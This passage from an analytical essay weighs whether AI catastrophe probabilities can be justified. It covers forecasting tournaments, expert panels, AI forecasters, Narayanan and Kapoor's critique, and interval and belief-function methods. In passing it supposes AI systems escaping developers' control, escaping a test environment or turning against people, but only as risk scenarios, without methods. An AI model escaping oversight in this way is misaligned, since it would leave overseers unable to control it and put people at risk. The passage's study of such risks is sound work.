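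The Institute also surveyed the general public, whose estimates of the chance of extinction were about a million times lower when it asked for odds ("1 in so many") instead of a percentage. Someone who thinks extinction is possible but very unlikely may write 1% when asked for a percentage and "1 in 10 million" when asked for odds. An employee of the Institute expected a much weaker effect among the tournament's participants, who had thought about the subject before or were used to probabilities. That is reasonable, but even an effect a hundredth as large would change the estimates by a factor of ten thousand, so it needs testing.

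The research group AI Impacts has surveyed far more people, though less intensively. Its 2022 and 2023 surveys went to researchers who had recently published in leading AI venues. Critics complain of non-response bias, since researchers who worry about AI may be more likely to reply. A survey dated December 2024, apparently a later one in the series, asked about the chance of human extinction or extreme disempowerment. The commentator Richard Hanania reproduces its results, in which a quarter of the researchers answered 1% or less, half answered 10% or less, and a quarter answered 25% or more. He concluded that the field cannot agree on anything. That somewhat overstates the disagreement, since most of these researchers put the chance well above zero, but their answers are of limited use to an official.

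### The answers to the short-range questions

Besides questions about extinction, the tournament included many with near deadlines. By the time the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, 38 of the 172 questions had answers.

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. Four of the questions were about AI systems' scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and about a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils. On average, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes a probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%. The Olympiad result, which came in July 2025, surprised both groups most. The superforecasters had given it a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%, which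 would give Brier scores of about 0.95 and 0.84.

The forecasters who underestimated progress in AI overestimated it in green technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about a thirtieth of what the superforecasters had expected and a sixtieth of what the experts had. So a general habit of underestimating technology cannot explain their errors on AI.

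Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's answers was much more accurate than individual forecasts, though it still did not beat the trend rule. The Institute notes that the questions suited these rules, because many were about unlikely events that did not happen or about quantities that change slowly.

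The Institute compared each participant's short-range accuracy with their estimates of the long-range dangers, hoping to learn whose view of extinction to trust, and found correlations close to zero. The most accurate quarter were neither more nor less worried than the rest. This result doesn't support preferring the superforecasters' 0.38% because of their record, or the experts' 3% because they did less badly on AI.

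Samotsvety, a group with an excellent record in forecasting competitions, gave higher odds of an AI disaster than the tournament's superforecasters did. A commenter on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* guesses that Samotsvety's members know more about AI and have thought about it for longer, but notes that the two groups answered differently worded questions.

### The record up to autumn 2026

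Since summer 2025 the Institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP. It puts new questions every few weeks to leading AI scientists, economists, staff of AI companies and policy specialists, as well as to superforecasters and the public. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026 it asked about a catastrophe caused directly by AI, in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. Insider.gr, in a Greek version of a Bloomberg article, gives the answers:

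| Catastrophe caused by AI | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median expert | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Median superforecaster | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |

Hubinger's "more than 10%" for extinction within a decade is further from these figures than it seems, because LEAP's question also covers disasters that most people survive. Anyone answering both questions should therefore give a higher probability for LEAP's than for extinction.

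The median expert's figures also imply a nearly constant yearly risk. At a constant rate, a 0.3% risk by the end of 2030 would grow to about 1.6% by 2050 and 4.9% by 2100, almost exactly what the median expert said. People who think that more capable systems are more dangerous would normally forecast a steeper rise. The experts may expect defences to improve as fast as AI capabilities, or they may have extended a small number to a longer period without much thought, as people did in Tetlock's study.

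In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts' estimates of the chance of catastrophe varied considerably with how fast they were told AI would advance. The median expert gave a 2% chance of catastrophe by 2100 in the slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, and 10% in the rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical work.

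The panel's record on AI progress is therefore important, and it looks poor. The Institute conceded in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* makes the same criticism of superforecasters and of AI systems that make forecasts. Its recent example is that they gave only a 5% chance to AI solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous unsolved problems in mathematics, during 2026. It offers two explanations. One is that forecasters usually start from how often something happened in the past and adjust a little, which may be the wrong method for a field where a few large ideas, such as the steady gains from building bigger models, have predicted better. The other is that the misses share a cause. If AI improves faster than expected, it beats the forecasts on mathematics, programming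 and reading at once, so ten wrong forecasts may be little more informative than one.

Forecasts of when AI will match people in general have moved too. On the forecasting website Metaculus, the typical date for the first general AI system was still decades away in 2020, but by late July 2026 it was October 2032. A well-calibrated forecaster changes her mind often, but nobody should be able to predict the direction, because she should already have made any change that was predictable. Such a large shift therefore suggests that the older forecasts were too late, though the question is still open and the new date could be too early. Using a more demanding definition, LEAP's experts gave a median date of 2050, assuming that it happens this century (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026).

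Some forecasters have erred in the other direction. AI 2027 is a scenario published in 2025 by the AI Futures Project, the group to which Thomas Larsen belongs. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes its central idea as the automation of AI research leading to a surge in what AI can do, followed by a range of dangers. Early in 2026 the AI Futures Project graded its own predictions for 2025. It estimated that the quantities it could measure had advanced at very roughly 65% of the predicted pace, and judged most of its descriptive predictions to be on schedule. Although the grading was not independent, the predictions were specific enough to be proved wrong, and the group published a result that went against them.

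AI systems are the newest forecasters. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that in September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. The cup is a seasonal contest on a wide range of events. The same month, the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), which uses several leading language models. Each week, every model searches the web, reads sources and submits probabilities with its reasons, according to the institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026).

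AIRO's first figures, reported in Harford's column, were close to the human experts'. The models estimated the chance of AI killing about a tenth of humanity at below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. This agreement is weak confirmation, because models that search the web can find the human panels' published answers. Their success in contests also comes from questions that close within months. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* points out that nobody has yet tested how well they forecast decades ahead. It adds that about a year earlier they did markedly worse on conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens.

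### Milestones, and an event without precedent

This record is useful for milestones such as a test score or a medal, because the forecasts come due within a few years, graders can count the misses, and users can correct for them. If a LEAP report forecasts that AI will probably reach a given score by 2029, a reader has reason to expect it sooner, though AI 2027's overshoot shows that it is possible to correct too far.

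If the experts underestimate AI progress, the world is closer to their rapid scenario than they think, and the risk of catastrophe is higher by their own estimates. But even someone certain of rapid progress would reach only the experts' figure for that scenario, which is 10% by 2100 instead of 5%. Reaching Hubinger's number would require disagreeing with the experts about what very capable systems will do, and no forecasting record covers that.

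More short-range results are unlikely to settle that disagreement, because the people most and least worried about AI in the 2022 tournament largely agreed on 45 shorter-range indicators while differing widely about extinction. Their forecasts for the next few years can therefore be right or wrong together. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how the Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people from the two sides to look for questions, answerable by 2030, that would change their minds. The two groups differed by about 20 percentage points on the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100, and one of the best questions they found would be expected to narrow that gap by about one point. They were much closer on whether AI would severely harm humanity within the next thousand years, to which the sceptics gave 30% and the worried group 40%.

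A good record may be worth little here, as one question in Tetlock's study shows. In 1997 he also asked forecasters for the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat over the next 10, 50 and 100 years. For the first ten years, specialists in proliferation said 5% on average and the others said 13%. Nobody used one, so the specialists got better scores on this question too. Tetlock and his colleagues then worked out the scores for an imaginary history with a nuclear war before 2007. The specialists' average Brier score for the war forecasts would have been worse, at 0.85 against 0.73, even though they had the better record on proliferation. The two groups gave nearly the same answers for the longer periods, about 30% for 50 years and 40% for 100, so their records could not help anyone choose between them. Extinction forecasts are even harder to check, because nobody would be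 left to grade them after an extinction, and because the probabilities are so low that no feasible number of graded forecasts would reveal whether someone habitually says 1% when the truth is one in a million.

AIRO's designers have a partial workaround for this problem. Their models also forecast smaller disasters, starting at losses of about a billion pounds or a thousand lives, and Harford thinks these might teach us something about the larger ones. LEAP has a similar question about an event caused by AI that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave it a 62% chance by 2050 and the median superforecaster 70%, so graders may well have such an event to check forecasts against.

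Lessons from small disasters will apply to a catastrophe only to the extent that both have the same causes. LEAP's participants expected the smaller event to come most often from errors that AI introduces into power grids and other critical systems, or from cyberattacks. For the death of a tenth of humanity, they named engineered diseases, autonomous weapons, nuclear escalation and an AI system that turns against people. Military systems appear in both lists, but even a long record of accurate forecasts about power cuts would not show that a forecaster knows anything about engineered diseases.

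## Whether an AI catastrophe can be given a justified probability

A forecaster with no relevant record has to justify a probability of catastrophe in some other way. In their July 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor examined the possible ways and concluded that none works for human extinction caused by AI. When they reposted the essay in October 2026, they added that the newer estimates are no more rigorous than the old ones.

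Narayanan and Kapoor take their standard of justification from politics. A government that restricts people's freedom because of a probability owes them an explanation, whereas someone who publishes odds on a horse race does not, because nobody has to act on those odds. The government can get its explanation only from the forecaster, so Narayanan and Kapoor ask how she might convince a sceptic who shares her basic assumptions about the world. She could argue from past cases, argue from a theory, or ask the sceptic to trust her judgement.

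Hubinger's post gave only an event and a time period. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an estimate must also specify how people are using the AI system and give the evidence and assumptions behind the figure.

### Past cases

Forecasters have proposed reference classes such as extinct animal species, but none of them shows whether superintelligence is possible or whether people would lose control of it. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that these are forecasters' main uncertainties.

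An obvious objection is that every event is unique in some way, so choosing a reference class always takes judgement. Tetlock gives the example of Greece leaving the euro. No country had ever left by 2015, but a forecaster could still count a Greek exit as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman, 2024) adds the example of nuclear escalation. Hickman, who worked for Metaculus, cites James Acton's view that predicting the next wartime use of nuclear weapons from the only one so far is about as hard as predicting the 2024 US election from the contests held before 1804, but still worth trying.

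Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the difference is one of degree, but its size matters. Suppose one forecaster treats AI as another invention, and none of 10,000 earlier inventions ended humanity. A common rule for estimating the probability of events that have never happened adds one to the number of catastrophes and two to the number of cases, which gives about 1 in 10,000. Suppose another forecaster treats AI as a more capable species entering the territory of a less capable one, and finds that one in ten such arrivals wiped out the weaker species. Her estimate is 10%, a thousand times higher. The insurer's two accident records differed by only a fifth, so the insurer could set a price without deciding which record was better.

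Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, accepts that counting inventions is not enough. His post *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* starts from the fact that technologies do not usually destroy the world, then raises the probability for AI because it is more likely to do so than an ordinary invention. This reasoning is sensible, but the answer depends almost entirely on how much he raises the probability, and he has no data to determine that.

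### Asteroids and terrorists

A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can work out how the frequency falls as the energy rises, so they can estimate the frequency of impacts larger than anyone has seen. They can also use data from nuclear weapons tests and some physics to estimate roughly how big an impact must be to darken the sky with dust and ruin farming worldwide. That is why Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for asteroids.

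The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, tried the same thing with terrorism, where there is plenty of data but no such theory. Researchers had compiled over 13,000 attacks over 50 years and found that the number of attacks falls in a regular pattern as the death toll rises. Extending the pattern to the whole human race gives a 3 in a billion chance that a terrorist attack will cause extinction in the next 50 years. titotal advises against taking this figure seriously, because the data cover three powers of ten and the extension covers seven more. The slope's exponent also varied between 1.5 and 3 during the period. Over seven powers of ten, that difference changes the answer by a factor of 10^(7 × 1.5), or about 30 billion.

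AI forecasters have less to work with than asteroid forecasters. Some have estimated when AI will match people in general ability by assuming that it will need about as many computations as a human brain and guessing how many a brain performs. Narayanan and Kapoor find both assumptions far weaker than those behind the asteroid estimate, and neither concerns loss of control.

Even a forecaster with a model has to allow for the chance that it is wrong. Nick Bostrom, whom Narayanan and Kapoor quote, thinks this allowance often dominates the estimate when the danger is improbable and poorly understood. Suppose a model puts a risk at 1 in a million, but the analyst sees a 1% chance that the model is wrong and would put the risk at 5% if it is. Her overall figure is then about 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000, and nearly all of it comes from her two guesses rather than the model. Narayanan and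 Kapoor conclude that anyone who makes this allowance will end up with a guess. Asteroid forecasts need the allowance too, but it can be small because astronomers have tested their model so thoroughly.

### Credences with nothing behind them

A forecaster who has neither past cases nor a theory can still state a credence. Narayanan and Kapoor call such credences "feelings dressed up as numbers". They read the reasons that participants in the 2022 tournament gave, and found speculation instead of the models they had hoped for. One idea was that an AI might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make computers run faster. Another was that it might look for resources in space and leave the Earth alone. Researchers who take the danger seriously describe the method similarly. Grey and Segerie write that there is no standard way to calculate p(doom). *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025)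 splits the probability into four components but offers only "rough numerical guesses" for them.

Alexander first defends such numbers as clearer than words. An expert might call it very unlikely that people will reach Pluto by 2050, and also very unlikely that they will reach the Andromeda galaxy, although the second would require overturning known physics. Percentages show the difference. Hickman cites a survey in which 23 NATO officers attached widely varying probabilities to the same common phrases. She notes that Narayanan and Kapoor themselves use the word "negligible", which leaves readers to guess what probability they mean.

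One of her examples supports her case in a way she did not intend, because it contains a mistake that phrases like "very unlikely" and "somewhat less unlikely" would have hidden. She imagines a sceptic who gives AI catastrophe a chance of one in a million, and who would raise it to one in a thousand if an AI-assisted cyberattack shut down the US power grid for a day. He gives such an attack a 1% chance. These numbers are inconsistent. If they were right about the attack, his present estimate should be at least 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000, which is ten times the figure he gave. To keep his estimate of one in a million, he could move to at most one in 10,000 after an attack.

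But a clearly stated belief can still be a bad one, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that the number stays clear once it reaches the public. They think experts turn vague fears into precise-looking numbers, which officials then turn back into vague fears. They mention Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who gave a p(doom) of 15% and called herself an optimist about technology.

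Alexander claims that someone who knew nothing about whether AI could destroy the world should put the probability at 50%. In the podcast episode *69 contra scott alexander on probability*, Ben Chugg and Vaden Masrani call this insane. A standard objection is that someone equally ignorant about whether AI will destroy the world with a virus, with nuclear weapons or with robots would have to give each of these 50%, and the probabilities of three mutually exclusive outcomes cannot add up to 150%. Alexander's view does not depend on the claim, since he adds that everyone does know something, such as how rarely the world has ended. The danger is that people treat their ignorance as a reason for a fairly high number. titotal imagines Ed, who knows nothing about volcanoes and is asked for the chance of a giant eruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years. Ed says 5% because he thinks it would be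 arrogant to be 99% sure that there won't be one, but scientists put the chance at about 1 in 14,000.

Alexander also argues that a probability doesn't have to show how much its holder knows. A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and so does a coin that someone suspects is biased without knowing which way. He is right about a single bet, but the two probabilities can diverge as evidence comes in. After ten heads in a row, the chance of another head is still 50% with the fair coin. With the other coin it is about 92%, if every degree of bias seemed equally likely at the start. An official deciding whether to act now or wait for more research needs to know which kind of 50% she has been given. Narayanan and Kapoor refer to work by Friedman and Zeckhauser on this problem, and judge that AI forecasts lack a sound basis in evidence and a narrow range of reasonable opinion, which are two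 of the marks of a trustworthy estimate.

Alexander's best argument is about forecasters such as Samotsvety. If they put the chance of a president's impeachment at 17%, that number is useful because they are well calibrated. An oil trader who used their figures would make more money than one who picked numbers at random. Alexander says that anyone who objects to calling this a probability can call it a "shmrobability" and use it in the same way. Hickman gives the example of Metaculus, where by 15 December 2021 forecasters gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. The figure jumped to 70% on 11 February 2022, two days after Al Jazeera ran the headline "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". Russia invaded on 24 February.

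This argument works against people who deny that a one-off event can have a useful probability, but Narayanan and Kapoor don't deny it. They say they largely agree with Alexander and object to the evidence for one kind of forecast. Samotsvety's 17% was useful because the group had earned trust on similar political questions. According to Pinker's *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), Alexander has put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at one in five and at one in three on different occasions. No track record shows which estimate deserves more trust.

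He also replies that citing an expert's probability is a way of referring readers to her reasons. Mentioning that the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio gives a 20% chance of catastrophe is, he says, like mentioning that climatologists believe in global warming, since anyone who wants the arguments can read them. The comparison is weaker than he suggests. A layperson can rely on climatologists without reading their papers because they agree on the main point. But AI researchers disagree widely, as the survey that Hanania discusses showed, so a layperson would have to judge their arguments to decide which of them to rely on.

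### Why the estimates are so far apart

In a survey that titotal reproduces, AI experts put the chance of human extinction within five years at anywhere from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10. One reason the estimates vary so much is that a probability can always be smaller, so there is no limit to how far off a low guess can be. By contrast, people who don't know the population of Tanzania can still rule out 500 and 20 billion.

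Estimates also depend heavily on starting points. In one experiment, people who had just seen a high number come up on a roulette wheel gave higher estimates of how many African countries belong to the United Nations. titotal thinks the same effect explains why the public's estimates of extinction risk fell so steeply when the Forecasting Research Institute asked for odds instead of percentages. A well-known thinker's figure can also become a starting point. If she guesses 5% in a report, others may settle near 5% out of respect for her, and newcomers will then take it for a consensus.

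Estimates built from several steps can spread even further. If an analyst multiplies five probabilities and is typically wrong by a factor of three on each, the result will typically be wrong by a factor of about 12 if the errors are independent, and by more if they are not. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. He assumed that Trump had to get through six stages with an even chance at each, and (1/2)⁶ is about 1.6%. But the popularity that gets a candidate through one stage also helps him through the next, so the true chance was probably much higher. Likewise, an AI that had already escaped its developers' control might also be able to get past later defences.

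Some of the disagreement comes from people's general outlook. The Forecasting Research Institute found that participants who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for engineered diseases and nuclear weapons, which suggests that they were not responding only to evidence about AI. *The Economics of p(doom)* summarises work by Field (2025), which found that AI experts fall into two camps, one that sees AI as a tool people can control and one that sees it as an agent they can't. Field also found that experts' estimates depended partly on how familiar they were with the main arguments about AI safety.

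titotal concludes that the numbers are more likely to confuse people than to inform them. The spread alone does not prove this, because one expert in a divided field may have reasoned better than the rest. It does mean that an official who cannot tell which expert that is learns little from any one figure.

### Two forecasters and a floor of 1%

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasters' track records cannot show whose estimates to trust for tail risks, which are rare events at the extreme end of the range of possible losses. Suppose one forecaster says that AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction, another says one in a million, and the first has the better record. The first forecaster may be better on everyday questions but greatly exaggerate rare dangers, and they claim that no scoring rule penalizes this exaggeration enough for it to show up in the record.

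They support the claim with a thought experiment about two forecasters, F and G, who both know the true probability of each event. That probability is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. F always states it. G does too, unless it is below 1%, in which case he says 1%, even if the truth is 0.2% or one in a million. F is the better forecaster, but they say it would take about a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance that F outscores G under the logarithmic score, and a trillion under the Brier score. They conclude that a habit of overestimating tail risks is "simply empirically undetectable".

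A footnote gives the reasoning. G's floor is q = 1%, and F and G differ only on events whose true probability is below it, which make up a share q of all events. On those events, F's average lead in the logarithmic score is proportional to q, so over all events it is proportional to q². Random variation in each score is far larger, with a variance of about 0.1. Detecting a lead of q² therefore takes on the order of 1/q⁴ forecasts, or 100 million. In the Brier score, F's lead over all events is proportional to q³, so the number is on the order of 1/q⁶, or a trillion. The footnote leaves out the constants, and including them raises the totals to roughly two billion and two trillion.

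But this working assumes that F and G forecast *different* events. Organisers of forecasting tournaments normally give everyone the same questions, and then most of the luck cancels out. Whenever the true probability is above 1%, F and G give the same answer and get the same score, whatever happens. Only the tail questions, those with a true probability p below q, can separate them. On each of these, F's lead in the logarithmic score is

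- about q − p if the event does not happen;
- −ln(q/p), a loss, if it does.

F therefore gains a little on almost every tail question and occasionally loses more. For a given p, her average lead is about (q − p) − p ln(q/p). The average of this over all p from 0 to q is q/2 − q/4 = q/4. The variance comes almost entirely from the few events that happen, so it is about the average of p(ln(q/p))², which is also q/4.

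After n tail questions, then, F's total lead averages nq/4, with a standard deviation of √(nq/4). On a bell curve, a quantity has a 95% chance of being positive if its average is 1.645 standard deviations above zero. So

√(nq/4) = 1.645, which gives n = 1.645² × 4/q ≈ 10.8/q.

For q = 1%, this is about 1,100 tail questions. One question in a hundred is a tail question in this thought experiment, so F and G would need about 110,000 questions in all. The same calculation for the Brier score gives about 800 tail questions, or 80,000 questions in all. These figures rely on a bell curve, which fits only roughly here because only about five of the events would happen. An exact calculation gives about 1,400 tail questions instead of 1,100, and about 1,000 instead of 800 for the Brier score.

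So the true requirement is about a thousandth of Narayanan and Kapoor's figure for the logarithmic score, and less than a millionth of their figure for the Brier score. Larger exaggerations are easier to catch. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events whose true chance is one in a million. Almost certainly none of them will happen. If 1% were right, the chance that none happened would be only 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A feasible number of graded forecasts could therefore expose someone who habitually says 1% when the true chance is one in a million.

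To run such a test, the organisers would have to write hundreds of questions about rare events such as dam failures and bank collapses, and choose them so that one shock could not cause many of the events at once. The 2022 tournament had 172 questions, and most were not about events this rare.

A forecaster who passed the test would have shown that she can forecast dam and bank failures, but that may not be enough to trust her on AI extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine someone with an excellent record on elections who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Nobody should believe her, because an alien landing is too unlike an election. AI extinction may be too unlike a dam failure in the same way. Their premise that nobody can measure skill at forecasting AI extinction therefore holds, but only because AI extinction has no reference class, and the arithmetic adds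 no separate support.

### Whether the estimates are too high

Narayanan and Kapoor also think the published estimates are probably inflated. Many people go into AI research because they believe AI will change the world, and that makes it easy to believe it might end the world. Among people who work on AI safety, a high p(doom) has become a sign of commitment, and hobby forecasting attracts people who already worry about extinction. Averaging many people's answers does not remove a bias they all share. In election forecasting, a shared bias would show up after a few elections, but forecasts of AI extinction cannot be checked against repeated outcomes.

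Selection can also lower the estimates, because people who are convinced that AI will kill everyone may refuse to build it, and so drop out of surveys of those who do. Company leaders have a financial reason to play down the danger, although Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have all mentioned figures of about 10–25%, according to *The Economics of p(doom)*. The same work repeats a warning that Metaculus forecasts are probably too optimistic, because points will not matter if everybody dies. A player who cares only about her score should therefore give extinction no chance. However, one result from the 2022 tournament favours Narayanan and Kapoor. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the participants who were best at predicting other people's views gave lower estimates of every catastrophe.

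Narayanan and Kapoor's most technical reason for expecting inflated numbers is weak. They argue that because the logarithmic score penalizes underestimates of rare events so heavily, an unsure forecaster will choose the high end of her range. But suppose she has ten equally plausible models, nine putting the risk near zero and one putting it at 10%. Her credence should be the average, about 1%, which also gives her the best expected score. That is higher than the estimates from nine of her models, but it isn't inflated. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in a footnote that the average scores best and suggest that the median may be closer to what people mean by a true belief, but calculating an expected value requires the average.

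They decline to give the same attention to reasons forecasters might underestimate the risk. They reason that people are using high estimates to argue for restrictions, so the burden of proof falls on those estimates.

### What a government owes, and to whom

That burden of proof comes from their premise that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their example is a ban on releasing AI models openly, for anyone to download and modify. Such a ban would greatly harm some companies and researchers and leave others unaffected, and those harmed could fairly ask why they should bear this burden for a danger that nobody can demonstrate.

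Narayanan and Kapoor treat permission as the default and expect governments to justify restrictions. This presumption is reasonable when someone risks only her own money or health, but weaker when she puts her neighbours at risk. The people whom an unregulated AI system might kill could also ask for a justification. A town council may order a company to move its store of explosives away from a school without first calculating the chance of an explosion. The council owes the company an explanation, but it can explain the order by describing how explosives go off. So even if governments must justify costly rules, the justification need not be a probability.

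The premise is also limited to public policy. Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to forecasting extinction as an academic exercise, or to companies using such forecasts in private decisions. They want forecasters to explain their methods and evidence, and praise the 2022 tournament for doing so. For public policy they prefer forecasts of milestones, such as AI's effects on employment, because a good record on earlier milestones is evidence that forecasts of later ones will be accurate. They also think that governments need less justification for cheap precautions than for drastic ones.

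Even milestone forecasts can mislead if the question is badly chosen. When they wrote, Metaculus gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. They agreed with that figure because the question defined a match by graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, but they thought exam results were weak evidence of whether AI would replace workers. Harford tells of a mainframe computer maker whose planners forecast the world's demand for computing power but did not ask whether people would get it from mainframes or from laptops and games consoles. Even a perfect forecast would not have helped the company decide what to build.

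Hickman replies that people who refuse to give a probability are using one anyway. Narayanan and Kapoor claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, and they recommend policies that make sense across a range of estimates. Hickman asks how large the increase would be and what range they mean. They do hint at a number when they remark that Khan's 15% is about a thousand times what they would call optimistic, which puts their own limit for optimism near 0.015%. A reader who commented on the essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restrictions would make it worse.

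People who can't justify a probability for an AI catastrophe can still have reasons to think that a policy raises the risk, just as a householder can know that a lock makes burglary less likely without knowing how common burglary is. But to judge whether the lock is worth its price, the householder needs at least a rough idea of how common burglary is. Similarly, deciding whether to adopt a burdensome restriction on AI or do without it requires at least a rough idea of how likely a catastrophe is.

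Still, a decision is weaker evidence of a person's beliefs than Hickman suggests. A manager who turns down the $2 million safeguard that would prevent a $100 million accident acts like someone who puts the chance of the accident below 2%, but she may have no such belief. She may have refused because she could not justify the expense to her shareholders, or because she expected better information next month. Asking her for a number is useful because it would show which it was, but it would not make the number better justified.

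Another reader of the essay argued that AI risk has no baseline, a difficulty neither side had addressed. Astronomers can calculate the chance of an asteroid impact assuming nobody tries to deflect it, and officials can use that figure to judge whether deflection is worth paying for. AI has no equivalent figure because people build the systems and try to make them controllable as part of the same work. A forecaster's 5% may already allow for laws that she expects governments to pass. An official who reads it as the risk without those laws might decide that 5% is tolerable and drop them, although the forecaster would have said 15% if she had expected no such laws. To judge a law, the official needs estimates of the risk both with and without it.

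## Partial quantification: ranges, belief functions and models of single pathways

Someone who cannot justify a single probability of an AI catastrophe may still be able to give a range, show how much evidence points each way, or estimate the risk from a single pathway to harm. Nuclear engineers faced a similar problem in the 1970s, when they had to estimate how likely a reactor was to melt down with almost no past meltdowns to count. All three methods leave something out, and anyone who uses the results needs to know what is missing.

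### Ranges and the strength of knowledge

*Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) explains how risk scientists use probability intervals. An evaluator might say that an AI model has a 25% to 50% chance of giving inaccurate information, rather than a 40% chance. She means that she is at least as confident of an error as she is of getting two heads in two coin flips, and no more confident than she is of getting heads in one. Like a credence, the interval describes her beliefs, but its width also shows how little she knows.

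Intervals widen in relative terms when an analyst multiplies them along a chain of events. Suppose an analyst gives a 20–40% chance that an AI agent escapes from its test environment, and a 10–50% chance that it does serious damage if it escapes. The chance of both is then between 0.2 × 0.1 = 2% and 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%. The top of this range is ten times the bottom, compared with twice for the first step and five times for the second.

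The ends of a range need reasons too. A range of 0–100% cannot be wrong, but it doesn't help anyone. The $2 million safeguard pays for itself if the probability is above 2%, so a range of 3–10% would be enough to justify it. A range of 1–10% would not, unless the manager also had a rule for choosing when the range includes the break-even point.

Risk scientists therefore also rate the "strength of knowledge" behind an estimate as strong, moderate or weak. The rating depends on factors including the data, the methods and the main assumptions. Wilson and colleagues point out that it is not a grade for the analyst. A careful assessment based on very little data gets a weak rating but may still be better work than a careless one with plenty of data. The rating also distinguishes cases that a single probability cannot, such as Scott Alexander's two coins. An official who hears "5%, weak knowledge"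 has more reason to pay for research before acting than one who hears "5%, strong knowledge".

Researchers often don't estimate how much their results might vary, even when they could easily do so. Wilson and colleagues reviewed studies of bias in hiring software, which researchers can test as often as they like, and found that 75% of the results had no such estimate.

### Belief and Plausibility

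A wide interval can mean that the analyst has strong evidence on both sides or hardly any evidence at all. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) proposes a way to tell these cases apart. The method comes from a theory of evidence that the statisticians Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s.

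The analyst has a total weight of 1, which the theory calls mass, and divides it into three parts. She gives m(C) to the evidence that a catastrophe will happen, m(N) to the evidence that it will not, and m(U) to what she does not know. Then

Belief = m(C)

Plausibility = m(C) + m(U) = 1 − m(N).

Belief measures how far the evidence supports a catastrophe, and Plausibility measures how far the evidence fails to rule one out. Ordinary probability has no m(U), so the two are equal.

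Lohn's example is a die with three visible sides, one with a star and two blank. Nobody has seen the other three. Only one of the six sides is known to have a star, so the Belief that a star will come up is 1/6. Two are known to be blank, so up to four could have a star, and the Plausibility is 4/6. A person who must give a single probability might say 1/3, the share of visible sides with a star, which assumes that the hidden sides are like the visible ones.

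Suppose, with invented numbers, that an analyst gives a mass of 0.02 to AI catastrophe this century and 0.38 to no catastrophe, and leaves 0.60 undecided. Her Belief in catastrophe is 0.02 and its Plausibility is 0.62. To get a single probability, she has to divide the undecided 0.60 between the two outcomes. If she divides it in proportion to the mass she has already assigned, as in the answer of 1/3 for the die, she gets 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.38) = 5%. If she divides it equally, she gets 0.02 + 0.30 = 32%. Two people with the same evidence could therefore report a p(doom) of 5% and 32% only because they treat their ignorance differently.

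Lohn shows that this could explain even larger disagreements. He compares sceptics who put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 0.1% with a worried group who put it at 25%. Both could have a Belief of 0.0005. The sceptics might give 0.4995 to the evidence against catastrophe and leave 0.5 undecided, while the worried group might give 0.0015 to the evidence against and leave 0.998 undecided. They would then agree on the strength of the evidence for catastrophe but disagree about how much is known. This is only a possibility, since nobody asked the two groups. Lohn thinks their stated reasons suggest that their Beliefs also differed.

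One weakness of the method is that experts have to choose the masses for AI by judgement, just as they would choose probabilities, whereas anyone can count the sides of the die. Lohn concedes that masses and probabilities are both attempts to quantify the unknowable. Another weakness is that Plausibility is high for anything people know little about. Someone who knows nothing for or against an alien landing next year should give it a Plausibility of 1, so an official who ranked dangers by Plausibility would put the least understood ones at the top.

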